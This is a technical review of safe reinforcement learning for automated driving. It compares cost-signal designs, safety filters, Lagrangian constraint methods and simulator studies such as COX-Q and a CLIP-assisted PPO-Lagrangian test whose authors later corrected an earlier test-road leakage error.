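
A state-wise constraint does little good if the cost appears only at a collision. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, 10 metres behind a stopped lorry, still has zero cost. But it needs 25 metres to stop when braking at 8 m/s², so it will crash unless it can steer round the lorry. To be useful, the constraint must also forbid states from which the car can no longer avoid a collision. The RSS safe gap is one way to define those states by formula.

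A network can also learn to recognise unsafe states. Hu and colleagues argue that limiting expected cost still leaves the probability of unsafe states too high for driving, so they added a network that looks five steps ahead. But they use a Lagrange multiplier to train the policy to respect the network's warnings, so the policy has a strong incentive to follow them but isn't guaranteed to.

Yan and colleagues similarly write that soft-constraint methods, including most Lagrangian ones, can still permit violations, especially early in training or in unfamiliar traffic, while hard-constraint methods block unsafe actions. They cite an earlier method that built hard constraints into the calculation of each action's value and outperformed both a modified reward and a Lagrangian method in its developers' own tests.

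### Limits on the worst outcomes

Another option is to still limit total cost, but only over the worst episodes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst share α of outcomes. If α is 10%, the average cost of the highest-cost tenth of episodes must stay below a limit.

Averaging cost over only the worst tenth of episodes distinguishes policies that have the same overall average, such as the two earlier examples with an average cost of 25. The worst tenth averages 25 if every episode has a cost of 25, but 125 if all the cost falls in a fifth of the episodes.

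CVaR adds much less when every crash costs the same and crashes are rare. Suppose a crash costs 10 and happens in one episode in 1,000. The worst tenth of those episodes contains the one crash and 99 episodes with no cost, so its average is 0.1, ten times the overall average of 0.01. Limiting the average of the worst tenth to 0.1 is therefore the same constraint as limiting the overall average to 0.01. If α, the fraction of episodes in the worst group, is smaller than the crash rate, every episode in that group is a crash and the average is 10. CVaR is useful when some episodes cost much more than others, but even then it makes the sampling problem worse, because the designer can use only the worst episodes to check whether the limit is met.

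Li, Yuan and colleagues suggest CVaR as one way to reduce their remaining collisions, but they didn't test it.

### What the rules depend on

A rule about distance depends on how accurately the car measures distance. Neither of the two highway designs tests this realistically. Yan and colleagues read the positions of other vehicles directly from the simulator, and the only sensor they use detects collisions. On a real road, a filter that fails to detect a cyclist could approve an action that hits them.

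Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reply that sensing is easier to test than driving decisions, because engineers can test the sensing software on recorded data instead of on the road. They also propose at least two independent ways of detecting every object, and claim that about 100,000 hours of recorded data would then be enough to support their target. If each of two systems made a dangerous error once in 32,000 hours, and the errors were independent, both would fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours.

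The weak point is the assumption that perception systems fail independently. Heavy rain can degrade cameras and laser sensors together, and two networks trained on the same data may both fail to recognise the same unusual vehicle. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model's logical foundations, cites later work on building uncertainty about perception into the rules.

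Objects that sensors cannot detect, such as a child behind a parked van, are a separate problem. If the car had to assume that someone was about to run out of every hidden space at top speed, it could hardly move along a street of parked cars. The rules therefore need a further assumption about what is likely to be there.

RSS also depends on assumptions about visible road users. One assumption in the worked example is that the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². If it brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 metres rather than 25, and in the worst case the rear car hits it at about 23 kilometres per hour. The proof is still correct, but it only covers braking up to the assumed limit. A designer could allow for any possible braking by assuming the front car can stop instantly, which would raise the safe gap to 65.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that this would make normal traffic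 impossible.

Even the ordinary gap may be too cautious for a busy road. At 20 metres per second, a lane of 4.5-metre cars keeping a 40.4-metre gap carries about 1,600 cars an hour. With the 22-metre gap, it carries about 2,700. The team replies that regulators can allow an automated car a shorter gap because it responds faster and brakes more effectively than a typical human driver. This is reasonable on a dry road, but the car would need different values for rain and ice, and would have to recognise when to use them.

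RSS defines who is at fault in a collision, which isn't quite the same as defining how to prevent one. Suppose a car has a green light and a pedestrian is waiting on the pavement at a red one. Under RSS, the car may pass at normal speed. If the pedestrian steps out when the car is too close to stop, the car isn't responsible, although it must still take any evasive action that wouldn't cause another accident. Fault therefore depends on whether the car could have avoided the collision once the pedestrian stepped out, not on whether it could easily have slowed down a few seconds earlier. On a residential street, the pedestrian has priority, so the car has to be ready to stop. Even at a green light, a careful human driver might slow down for a group of children at the kerb. A policy trained with a cost for every collision may learn to do the same, if its training includes enough children who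 step out.

The rules also cover only what someone has written down. A filter that checks distances to vehicles will let the car drive over a fire hose. Supporters can reply that cost functions have the same limitation, and that a written rule is easier to correct. An engineer who learns about the fire hose can add a rule and test it without retraining the policy, and an investigator can read the rule after an accident. This is an advantage, though each new rule may conflict with existing ones, and the car still needs a sensor that can recognise a hose.

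Filters can also hide problems in the policy. In the merging study, training stores the replacement action and its results, so the policy doesn't learn directly from what the rejected action would have led to. Such a policy may come to depend on the filter and could drive badly when the filter fails to intervene. Designers can check for this by recording how often the filter intervenes and by testing the policy in simulation with the filter off.

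## Whether costs should be equal, graded or given in advance

The designer of a cost signal has to decide whether a crash should carry a higher cost than leaving the road, whether the car should incur a cost before anything goes wrong, and whether the episode should continue after an unsafe event. Li and colleagues at TU Delft tried several designs and kept the simplest, which assigns a cost of 10 to every unsafe event and ends the episode immediately after most of them. Other researchers weight costs by the likely injury or assign a cost to getting into danger.

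### The COX-Q experiment

The Delft study tests an algorithm called COX-Q, short for Constrained Optimistic eXploration Q-learning. It is off-policy, which means it also learns from stored steps driven by earlier versions of the policy. This reduces the driving needed, but off-policy algorithms often explore without regard to cost, and their cost critics tend to predict too little of it. COX-Q uses more careful critics and controls exploration as follows:

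1. Five reward critics and five cost critics each predict a range of outcomes. From their disagreement, the algorithm estimates how high the return might be and how low the cost might be.
2. If the predicted cost is within the limit, the algorithm shifts the policy's action in the direction that most increases the optimistic estimate of return.
3. If the predicted cost is over the limit, the algorithm considers only directions that neither raise predicted cost nor lower predicted return. It picks the one closest to the ordinary Lagrangian compromise.
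4. The algorithm shortens the shift if the full shift would take predicted cost over the limit. If the cost is already over the limit and would rise further, the algorithm makes no shift.

Li and colleagues tested COX-Q in the SMARTS simulator. At an intersection and a T-junction, both without traffic lights, the car turns left across traffic and then changes lane. On the highway, it overtakes a slow vehicle while other vehicles change lanes freely. Each algorithm trained for 512,000 steps with a cost limit of 0.01 per episode, then drove 2,000 test episodes of up to 60 seconds. Because training took so long, the team used only one random seed per algorithm in each scenario.

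| Scenario and measure | PPO with PID multiplier | SAC-Lagrangian | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking: collisions | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Overtaking: off-road or wrong side | 99 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Overtaking: out of time | 0 | 2 | 1 | 887 | 0 |
| Overtaking: unsafe events in training | 3,697 | 1,570 | 1,544 | 3,215 | 1,665 |
| Intersection: collisions | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
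| Intersection: off-road or wrong side | 31 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Intersection: out of time | 0 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 0 |
| Intersection: unsafe events in training | 4,969 | 1,755 | 739 | 3,589 | 1,123 |
| T-junction: collisions | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| T-junction: off-road or wrong side | 94 | 26 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| T-junction: out of time | 0 | 0 | 17 | 86 | 5 |
| T-junction: unsafe events in training | 5,513 | 1,965 | 1,675 | 3,837 | 1,794 |

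ORAC is the most useful comparison because it was given the same type of critics as COX-Q and differed only in how it explored. On the highway, the two had almost the same number of collisions, but ORAC's car ran out of time in 44% of episodes and COX-Q's never did. ORAC also had about two to three times as many unsafe events during training. CAL, another off-policy algorithm, had the fewest unsafe events during training in all three scenarios, but it had more collisions than COX-Q in the tests.

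COX-Q's lead at the intersection is less certain. It had 14 unsafe events and ORAC had 19, a difference that could easily arise by chance in 2,000 episodes, and another training seed might have reversed the order. The PPO variant did far worse than the others, but 512,000 steps is very little training for an algorithm that learns only from newly driven episodes.

None of COX-Q's three policies met the cost limit. At the intersection, 14 events at a cost of 10 each over 2,000 episodes give an average cost of 0.07 per episode, seven times the limit. The average is 0.105 at the T-junction (21 events) and 0.515 on the highway (103 events). The true averages may be higher, because the published counts omit departures from the planned route, which also cost 10.

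Li and colleagues set the limit near zero so that predicted cost would stay above it throughout training. Reward and cost would then often conflict, giving the exploration method more to resolve. They used the limit as a reason to keep reducing cost and didn't claim to have met it. They partly attribute the highway collisions to the simulator, in which other vehicles change lanes instantly and without signalling. The results are therefore good evidence about which algorithm had fewer accidents in that one set of training runs, but they don't show whether COX-Q can stay within an achievable cost limit in driving.

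### Equal or graded costs

When Li and colleagues assigned different costs to different events, the car learned to drive off the road, which had the lower cost, instead of avoiding collisions. They cite MetaDrive as an example of graded penalties, although its documented default costs are all 1.0. They published no numbers for this design or the others they rejected, so readers can't tell how large the effects were.

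A simple example shows how grading could cause this. Suppose a collision costs 10, leaving the road costs 2, and either one ends the episode. A car about to hit another vehicle can steer off the road for a certain cost of 2, or brake and avoid the collision with probability q. Braking has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − q), which is below 2 only if q is above 80%. Early in training, braking works less often than that, so the policy learns to leave the road. The episode then ends, and the car gets little practice at braking. If both events cost 10, braking is the better choice whenever it has any chance of working.

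Li and colleagues found the problem especially severe when the car needed a series of actions to avoid a collision. Their simulated car has realistic limits on acceleration and steering, so it often has to start avoiding a collision several steps ahead, while a single turn of the wheel may take it off the road.

Equal costs per event don't always stop a driving policy from leaving its lane to avoid a collision. Policies trained with Exact Penalty Optimization still did so in tests by Hu and colleagues, where a long collision could apparently add up to more cost than leaving the lane. To remove the incentive, a designer has to equalise the total cost that follows from each event.

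Equal costs also fail to reflect that leaving the road is sometimes the right choice. A good driver will steer onto an empty verge to avoid a head-on collision, but equal costs give a learned policy no incentive to do so.

Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, instead base the cost on risk, which they calculate as the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. Their estimate of harm starts from how much the impact would change a road user's speed:

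> speed change of A = relative speed × mass of B ÷ (mass of A + mass of B)

Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car hits a cyclist, who weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, at a relative speed of 10 metres per second. The cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres per second and the car's by about 0.6. An S-shaped curve converts each speed change into a harm score between 0 and 1.

Li and Okhrin's cost function combines the average risk to everyone in the scene, the differences between individuals' risks, and the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. It weights all road users equally, though they note that a designer could give more weight to pedestrians and cyclists. They trained the policy in MetaDrive on recorded Waymo traffic, and they report that it reduced this ethical risk compared with baseline methods.

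The reward also includes fixed penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle, 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, and 15 for leaving the road. The car therefore can't reduce its penalty by driving off the road to avoid a vehicle. But these penalties would favour hitting a vehicle over swerving onto an empty verge, so any preference for the verge has to come from the cost signal.

A severity measure also has to specify whose injury counts. *BAP-SRL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same speed-change formula but applies it only to the automated car. By that measure, hitting the cyclist counts as about a ninth as harmful as hitting a 1,500-kilogram car at the same relative speed, because the cyclist barely slows the automated car. *BAP-SRL* compensates by giving the cyclist's costs a higher starting priority in training.

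The test uses a deliberately hard scenario at a junction in the CARLA simulator. A cyclist may run a red light in front of the car while one vehicle follows a metre behind and another drives alongside. Braking for the cyclist risks a collision from behind, so the safety constraints conflict and can cancel each other out in an ordinary Lagrangian update. The method keeps separate costs and limits for each of the three road users, and gives more weight to whichever costs look most urgent. In tests of 100 episodes, its collision rate was 9%, compared with 23% for standard PPO-Lagrangian and 44% for PPO without constraints. But its ride was the jerkiest of the methods tested.

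The 9% collision rate is better evidence for setting priorities among separate constraints than for weighting costs by severity. It doesn't show that severity weighting works, because the comparison varies how the algorithms combine the costs and includes no policy trained on equal costs. Each collision cost 50, so even a 9% rate means an average collision cost of 4.5, well above the limits for the three road users, which total 0.3.

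Separate limits could also discourage the car from leaving the road to avoid collisions. If this behavior pushes the off-road cost above its limit, training raises the off-road multiplier until the penalty for leaving the road outweighs the benefit of avoiding collisions.

### A cost at the event or an earlier warning

Because a cost critic needs many collisions to learn what leads to them, some designers add a cost that applies before a collision, based on the time remaining until one. Lian and colleagues start theirs at 1.5 seconds and increase it as the time falls, in proportion to the square of (1 − time ÷ 1.5). In *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperating cars, the cost function combines the cost of an actual collision with a time-to-collision term for the nearest vehicles ahead and behind. Other researchers derive this early cost from a vision–language model that examines images of the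 road.

Li and colleagues tried time to collision and a "risk field", which assigns risk to the space around each vehicle. Both sped up early learning, but the finished policies performed worse than those trained only on events such as collisions. They suggest that such measures cover only some types of danger and may discourage the car from exploring better solutions.

Time to collision can miss real danger and penalise safe driving. A car two metres behind another at the same speed isn't closing in, so its time to collision is infinite and it incurs no cost, although it would probably crash if the front car braked. With a three-second threshold, a car closing on a slow lorry at 8 metres per second incurs a cost once it is within 24 metres, even if it is about to pull out into an empty lane. A limit as low as 0.01 allows almost no costs of this kind, so the policy may learn not to overtake.

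The best evidence for giving costs before an event comes from simulated robots. He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, trained them in Safety Gym using CPO and PPO-Lagrangian with a cost limit of zero. Neither algorithm eliminated violations when the cost appeared only at the event. Setting the limit below zero, which no policy can satisfy, eliminated CPO's violations but greatly reduced its reward. It made little difference to PPO-Lagrangian.

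They then assigned a cost to every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard, equal to the reduction in distance. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned much less reward, while PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. Moving away again doesn't reduce the total, so the cost adds up even when a robot passes a series of hazards safely. The same would happen with a car driving down a street of parked vehicles.

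He and colleagues tried other hand-made costs without finding a good one, so they automated the search:

1. They generated 50 small neural networks at random. Each network turned the robot's hazard-sensor readings into an extra cost, which they added to the ordinary one.
2. They trained one CPO policy and one PPO-Lagrangian policy with each network.
3. They kept the tenth of the networks whose policies had the fewest actual violations. If more than a tenth had none, they kept those with the highest reward.
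4. They made random changes to these networks to produce the next generation, and repeated the process.

The search ran for seven generations, or about 700 training runs if each generation had 50 candidates. The winning network assigned a cost to the area just around each hazard, like a safety margin. With this extra cost, both algorithms reached zero violations in the original task, in three tasks that the search had not used, and with a wheeled robot. On a four-legged robot, only PPO-Lagrangian reached zero violations, because CPO never learned the task. Reward was lower than when training on the ordinary cost alone. A hand-made margin three times the usual size also eliminated violations, but with much less reward.

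The search scored each warning by the actual violations that remained, and a designer of driving costs can do the same by hand. A warning that lowers time-to-collision cost but leaves the crash rate unchanged hasn't helped. But driving would be a harder test for the winning network, because the hazards and pillars in its tasks stayed still, while a margin around a moving car has to depend on speed and direction. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) accounts for motion by learning which states are safe given how the car can move, and uses them to calculate a continuous cost before a collision happens.

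Hu and colleagues keep the warning out of the event cost. Their short-term constraint, the network that checks five steps ahead for unsafe states, has a different Lagrange multiplier from the long-term limit on average cost, so a warning doesn't use up any of the budget for crashes.

On randomly generated MetaDrive maps not used in training, the combined method finished 91% of drives with an average cost of 1.31. PPO-Lagrangian, which has only a long-term constraint, finished 63% with an average cost of 2.56. A trust-region version of the same algorithm had an average cost of 1.57 but finished only 27%. The average costs of the combined method and the trust-region version varied by about 1 between groups of tests, so the combined method is clearly better than that version only in finished drives. These results are some evidence against the Delft team's finding that warnings lead to worse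 policies, but the two studies used different simulators, algorithms and rules. Neither team tested the compromise of using warnings early in training and phasing them out later.

### Ending or continuing the episode

Li and colleagues also tried letting the episode continue after an unsafe event. Early in training, a car that left the road might stay off it until time ran out, which filled the stored data with useless unsafe states. In a full 240-step episode, a car that leaves the road at step 20 and never returns spends 92% of the episode off it. The data store could hold every step of the training run, so those steps would have stayed in it until training ended.

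MetaDrive reports the opposite experience with crashes, so its safety environment lets the car drive on after one. Both experiences can be true, because a car that scrapes a cone can usually drive on and learn from the rest of the trip, while a car stuck in a field beyond a complicated junction may learn nothing useful. A designer could therefore end the episode when the car leaves the road and let it continue after light contact, provided that the car can't lower its total cost by causing one event to avoid the other.

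If useful episodes are rare, the designer can also change how often the algorithm learns from each stored step. Li and Okhrin found that even their graded risk cost was close to zero most of the time, with occasional spikes. Their algorithm therefore learns more often from the steps where its predictions of reward or cost were most wrong. Li and colleagues suggest a similar method for sparse costs. Such methods give rare events more influence on training without changing their costs.

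### Constraints inferred from human driving

Designers can also try to learn the constraints from recorded human driving. If people regularly slow down where a reward for progress would favour keeping their speed, an algorithm can infer that a constraint applies there. This method, called inverse constrained reinforcement learning, could capture habits that are hard to write down, such as how much room drivers leave when they merge.

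Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIVE*, trained a model on recordings of traffic at intersections. It gives each change from one moment to the next a score φ, which is low for changes typical of human drivers:

> probability of the next state ∝ exp(−φ)

A planner then looks for a quick route on which φ never exceeds 0.05. It also has fixed rules for speed, acceleration and a gap of at least 10 metres to the vehicle ahead.

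Geng and colleagues tested the model on recordings from roundabouts and highways without retraining it, and the planned routes broke the inferred constraint at 0.00% of steps. But the routes broke the constraint labelled "collision" at 4.70% of steps on the roundabouts and 4.58% on the highways. That constraint requires the 10-metre gap, so a violation isn't necessarily a crash, but this is still a poor result for a rule the planner was supposed to enforce. Evidently a car can follow too closely and still drive in a typically human way by the model's measure.

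The perfect score for the inferred constraint is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the planner was required to keep φ low and was then tested on φ. On the intersection recordings, every method compared broke that constraint at less than 0.1% of steps. Geng and colleagues write that DRIVE had the lowest average violation rate and the best performance, but in their table CPO had a higher average success rate and a slightly lower average violation rate on both intersection recordings.

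Recordings of human driving contain very few emergencies, so a model that learns safety constraints from typical driving may classify a hard swerve around a child as a violation. The recordings also contain plenty of speeding and tailgating, which the model may classify as acceptable because they are common.

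## Whether trained policies keep their cost limits

A policy trained under a cost limit can still exceed it after training. At the Delft team's intersection, for example, COX-Q's average cost was seven times its limit. Tetteh and Fleming published a larger test in September 2026. They trained 36 policies in MetaDrive with a cost limit of 25 per episode, using PPO-Lagrangian, which increases the penalty on cost while the car is over the limit. Only one of the finished policies had an average cost below 25.

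The study's main question was whether a vision–language model, a network that compares pictures with text, could make PPO-Lagrangian safer. Half the policies were trained with such a model and half without.

### Scores from a vision–language model

The model was CLIP, which stayed frozen while the driving policy was trained. Every fourth step, CLIP compared an overhead picture of the car with eight descriptions. Four were of good driving, such as "the car is making safe forward progress along the road", and four were of bad driving, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle".

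The score for good driving became a small bonus in the reward. The score for bad driving, averaged over 20,000 steps, went into the formula that updates λ. The cost signal stayed the same. The policy never received the pictures, so it doesn't need CLIP to drive once it is trained.

Tetteh and Fleming used three difficulty levels. Easy maps have three road blocks and a traffic density of 0.1, Medium maps have five blocks and a density of 0.2, and Hard maps have seven blocks and a density of 0.35. Each policy trained for a million steps and then drove 50 test episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. Episodes continued after a collision or after the car left the road.

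| Level and method | Policies | Test episodes | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Episodes over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, PPO-Lagrangian alone | 3 | 150 | 81.0 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Easy, with CLIP | 3 | 150 | 194.7 | 38.7% | 32.7% |
| Medium, PPO-Lagrangian alone | 5 | 250 | 176.4 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Medium, with CLIP | 5 | 250 | 129.9 | 36.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard, PPO-Lagrangian alone | 10 | 500 | 149.8 | 39.2% | 31.6% |
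| Hard, with CLIP | 10 | 500 | 105.1 | 26.0% | 19.4% |

On Hard, CLIP reduced the share of episodes with a cost above 100 by 12.2 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 21.8). On Easy, it increased that share by 18.7 points (5.3 to 35.3). On Medium, the difference was 2 points, which could easily be due to chance because the interval runs from a fall of 8.8 points to a rise of 14.0.

The Hard result looks fairly solid, because nine of the ten policies trained with CLIP did better than the matching policy trained without it. But Tetteh and Fleming also have a second set of five CLIP policies with the same settings, because a different calibration they meant to test never took effect. In that set, 27.6% of Hard episodes had a cost over 100. Using those policies instead would have reduced CLIP's advantage from 12 points to 4.

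The harm on Easy is uncertain for a different reason, which is that each method has only three policies. There are only 20 ways to divide the six results into two groups of three, so even a perfect separation would have a 1-in-20 probability of arising by chance. But the second set of CLIP policies also did worse than PPO-Lagrangian alone on Easy, at 25.2%, as did policies trained with two other sets of descriptions. Tetteh and Fleming have not found the cause.

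### The average and the share of bad episodes

On Hard, the average cost was six times the limit for PPO-Lagrangian alone, at 149.8, and still more than four times the limit with CLIP. The reduction from 31.6% to 19.4% is therefore between two methods that both exceeded the limit.

The limit of 25 applies to a policy's average cost per episode, so the share of episodes over 25 doesn't measure whether the policy keeps it. Suppose 39% of a policy's episodes have a cost of 30 and the rest have a cost of 20. The average is about 24, so the policy keeps the limit. But a single episode in 100 can put a policy over the limit. If that episode has a cost of 1,000 and the other 99 have a cost of 20, the average is 29.8.

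One of the Hard policies trained with CLIP had a cost of 25 or less in 90% of its episodes, but its average cost was 27.1. On Medium, CLIP lowered the average cost from 176.4 to 129.9 but slightly raised the share of episodes with a cost over 25, so whether CLIP seems to help there depends on which measure is used.

Tetteh and Fleming call an episode with a cost over 100 a catastrophe, but the word can mislead. PPO-Lagrangian alone averaged a cost of 149.8 on Hard. Even if every other episode had the highest cost its category allows, the episodes over 100 must have averaged about 400. Each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, so in those episodes the car spent an average of at least about 400 steps, out of at most 1,000, off the road or in contact with something. That sounds more like a car stuck on the verge or pressed against a barrier than one in a violent crash.

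The policies also did much worse in testing than at the end of training. On Hard, the final training cost averaged 40.9 for PPO-Lagrangian alone and 43.8 with CLIP, over the limit but far below the test averages. Training used random traffic and random draws around the policy's preferred action, while the tests used fixed traffic and always took the preferred action. One possible explanation is that random steering sometimes frees a car that would stay stuck if it kept repeating its preferred action, but Tetteh and Fleming didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a designer who deploys the policy without the random draws should measure its cost without them.

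### Low cost from cars that barely move

On Hard, 28.6% of the episodes driven by policies trained with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% for PPO-Lagrangian alone. At MetaDrive's default reward of about one point per metre, the cars in these episodes hardly moved.

Without the episodes in which the car was inactive, 158 of 474 episodes (33.3%) are over 100 for PPO-Lagrangian alone, compared with 97 of 357 (27.2%) with CLIP. The gap between the methods falls from 12.2 percentage points to about 6, which suggests that inactivity could account for about half of the improvement. This adjustment is crude, because the inactive cars might have done unusually well or badly if they had driven.

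The average returns also suggest that CLIP made the cars drive less on Hard and more on Easy, with cost moving in the same direction as driving each time. On Hard, policies trained without CLIP had an average cost of 149.8 and an average return of −653. If the simulator applied MetaDrive's default penalty of 5 points at every unsafe step, penalties would have taken about 749 points off the return, which leaves about 96 points for driving. The same calculation leaves about 58 points for policies trained with CLIP, so they appear to have made roughly 40% less progress. On Easy, where CLIP raised the cost, it leaves about 128 points with CLIP and 98 without.

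The bonus may encourage waiting. It was worth up to about 62 points over a full 1,000-step episode, and a stationary car could collect it. If CLIP scores a parked car about as highly as a moving one, parking for the whole episode earns about as much as driving 60 metres, with no risk of collision. We can't tell whether the bonus has this effect without an experiment that isolates it, and none was run.

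The racing test in the same study is a more extreme case. In FormulaOne, a task from the Safety-Gymnasium collection, a race car follows a walled track with seven goals. None of the policies reached the first goal in 1,000 test episodes. PPO with no cost limit travelled furthest and had an average cost of 342. PPO-Lagrangian with CLIP travelled about 40% as far and had an average cost of 15.7, within the limit of 25. Tetteh and Fleming rightly don't count this as safer driving.

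Cost therefore has to be interpreted together with route completion. The share of episodes in which the car arrives with an acceptable cost is a better measure than cost per kilometre, which is undefined for a car that never moves. A parked car can't raise that share. Tetteh and Fleming report cost and return for MetaDrive but not how often the cars arrived, so readers can't calculate the share from their results.

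### Whether CLIP gave any warning

CLIP might still be useful if its scores changed before a collision. Tetteh and Fleming tested this on the racing track by checking, for every step without contact, whether a contact followed within the next 1, 3, 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. At 25 steps per second, 40 steps take 1.6 seconds.

They then calculated how often a score was higher at a step just before a contact than at a step with no contact coming. Guessing would give 50%. Across 96 combinations of score, policy and interval, the results ranged from 15% to just under 50%, so none of the scores tended to be higher before a contact. Counting the steps since the start of the episode did better, at 51% to 61%, because contacts tended to come later in an episode.

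The scores had almost no effect on λ either. CLIP's contribution to the update was never more than 0.005, while the typical gap between the average cost and the limit was about 15. When Tetteh and Fleming recalculated λ without CLIP's contribution, λ changed by less than 0.0004 in every run. Even a perfect warning would not have helped in that formula, because averaging over 20,000 steps removes the information about when the danger occurred.

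The timing of the CLIP scores wasn't measured in MetaDrive, so they may have given some warning there. But the formula for λ was the same, so any benefit on Hard almost certainly came through the reward bonus.

### Test roads that were also training roads

Three months earlier, the same two researchers had reached a very different conclusion in *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026). They wrote that CLIP could detect danger before a collision and that this made λ rise sooner. Their main evidence from traffic came from Medium, where the share of episodes with a cost above 100 fell from 41% to 26%. The 95% interval for this drop was 5 to 26 percentage points. They described the test roads as held out, meaning the policies had not trained on them.

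The test roads were also in the training pool. MetaDrive builds each road from a number called a scenario seed. To choose a road, it divides the requested seed by the number of roads in the pool and takes the remainder. With a pool of 100 roads, test seeds 10,000 to 10,019 have remainders of 0 to 19, so the simulator loads training roads 0 to 19.

Tetteh and Fleming had noticed this problem in June and described enlarging the pool to 10,000 roads as a remedy. But 10,000 divided by 10,000 also leaves a remainder of 0, so the test seeds still led to roads 0 to 19, which were still in the training pool. A working remedy would give the test roads a separate range of seeds that training can't reach.

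The size of the pool still matters, because the car may not have driven every road in its training pool. A million training steps contain at least 1,000 episodes. If the simulator picks roads at random, 1,000 episodes almost certainly cover any given road in a pool of 100, but they cover only about 10% of a pool of 10,000. If the episodes are shorter and there are 5,000 of them, they cover about 39% of the larger pool. The September tests may therefore have included many roads that were new to the car. Tetteh and Fleming didn't record which roads each policy had trained on, so they treat all their results as tests on familiar roads.

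*Seeing Before Colliding* reports that the 41% and 26% came from a pool of 10,000, but the September paper gives the pool as 100. The June tests had other faults. MetaDrive drew new traffic at every reset, so two methods could face different vehicles on the same road, and the simulator carried over some state between episodes. In September, Tetteh and Fleming held the traffic constant, started a new simulator for each episode, retrained the policies and more than doubled the number of test episodes. The improvement on Medium disappeared. Because they made these changes together, the fault in the seeds may not have caused the June result.

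Researchers rarely retract their own headline result within three months, and doing so makes the September paper much more useful. It also shows how easily a simulator test can produce a false safety result. An interval that excludes zero makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a mistake in how the test roads were chosen.

### Earlier results in MetaDrive and Safety-Gymnasium

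MetaDrive came with a safe-exploration benchmark in 2021. Its developers tested CPO, along with versions of PPO and SAC (another standard algorithm) that either subtracted the cost from the reward or used a Lagrange multiplier. The cost limit was 1 per episode, far stricter than 25, and training lasted 500,000 steps.

SAC with a penalty performed best but had many violations, and its cost peaked during training. SAC with a multiplier had a lower cost and performed only slightly worse, and the developers reported that it kept to the limit. They had added a PID controller to that version, so the result doesn't show that the plain Lagrangian method would have kept to the limit.

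Some of the same researchers soon found that SAC with an ordinary multiplier was highly unstable in MetaDrive, and they used a PID controller there too (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021, *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*). Their own method uses an expert policy to supervise the learner. At each step, the expert calculates how likely it would be to take the learner's action. If that probability is too low, the expert takes over and its action becomes a demonstration.

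The learner could exploit this arrangement by driving dangerously on purpose, so that the expert did all the driving while the learner collected the reward. Peng and colleagues therefore set the cost limit on the number of expert interventions per episode, rather than on crashes, and let λ rise when the expert had to step in too often. They report better safety than earlier methods, both in training and in tests on unfamiliar roads.

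They also prove an upper bound on expected failures during training, but they assume an expert that rarely chooses an unsafe action. With a discount of 0.99, the bound is more than 100 times the expert's own failure rate per step. The guarantee is therefore useful only with a very good expert, and a designer who already has one may not need another policy.

*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combined the Lagrangian method with a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next so that the algorithm can plan ahead. It reported nearly zero cost on Safety-Gymnasium tasks. This is good evidence that a learned policy can keep a strict limit, but the main tasks involve simulated robots moving among obstacles, with no traffic that reacts to them.

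### Learning from recorded drives

Offline learning avoids crashes in training, but the algorithm can't measure a policy's cost by driving, so a Lagrangian method has to update λ using a cost critic's predictions. These predictions are least reliable for actions the recorded drivers seldom took. If none of them overtook on a bend, the critic has no cost data from which to learn that doing so is dangerous.

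Offline methods therefore usually keep the policy close to the recorded behaviour. In a 2025 conference paper, Koirala and colleagues first train a cautious policy on the recordings, then look for more reward among the actions it classifies as safe. They report that the method stayed within its cost limits, including in driving tasks, and earned more reward than earlier methods.

The standard way of scoring these methods can count a method as safe even when it exceeds a cost limit. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, researchers divide a policy's cost by its limit, average the result over several limits, and call the method safe if the average is below 1. A method with costs of 5, 10 and 60 under limits of 10, 20 and 40 has ratios of 0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. These average 0.83, so the method counts as safe despite exceeding the third limit by half.

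### Why policies break their limits

Sparse costs are hard to predict. In a sample of 25,000 steps from the hardest racing track, only 269 had any cost, so a critic that always predicted no cost for the current step would be right almost 99% of the time. If an algorithm updates λ from a critic that predicts too little cost, it may settle above its cost limit without detecting the excess. This can't fully explain the MetaDrive results, because PPO-Lagrangian updates λ from recorded costs, and those were over the limit at the end of training.

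The slow growth of the multiplier λ probably explains more of the failure. Tetteh and Fleming updated λ with Adam, a common optimiser that rescales each step by the size of recent gradients. Two of their Hard runs began with costs 45 and 150 above the limit, but λ rose by 0.035 in both. At that rate, λ takes about 570,000 steps to reach 1, more than half of the training run. In their June experiments, the final λ on Hard ranged from 0.10 to 0.93 across five policies trained with CLIP. The policy with the lowest λ had a cost over 100 in 55% of its episodes.

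The rescaling could also explain why changing the cost limit had little effect on the racing track. Tetteh and Fleming tried limits of 15, 25 and 35 with PPO-Lagrangian and CLIP's reward bonus. Average costs over the last ten rounds of training were 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5, with the first and last figures coming from one policy each. All three costs were above their limits, so λ would have risen at a similar rate under each limit. A larger step size or longer training might have helped. PPO-Lagrangian with a PID controller averaged about 22 over the same rounds, under its limit of 25, but it too made almost no progress along the track.

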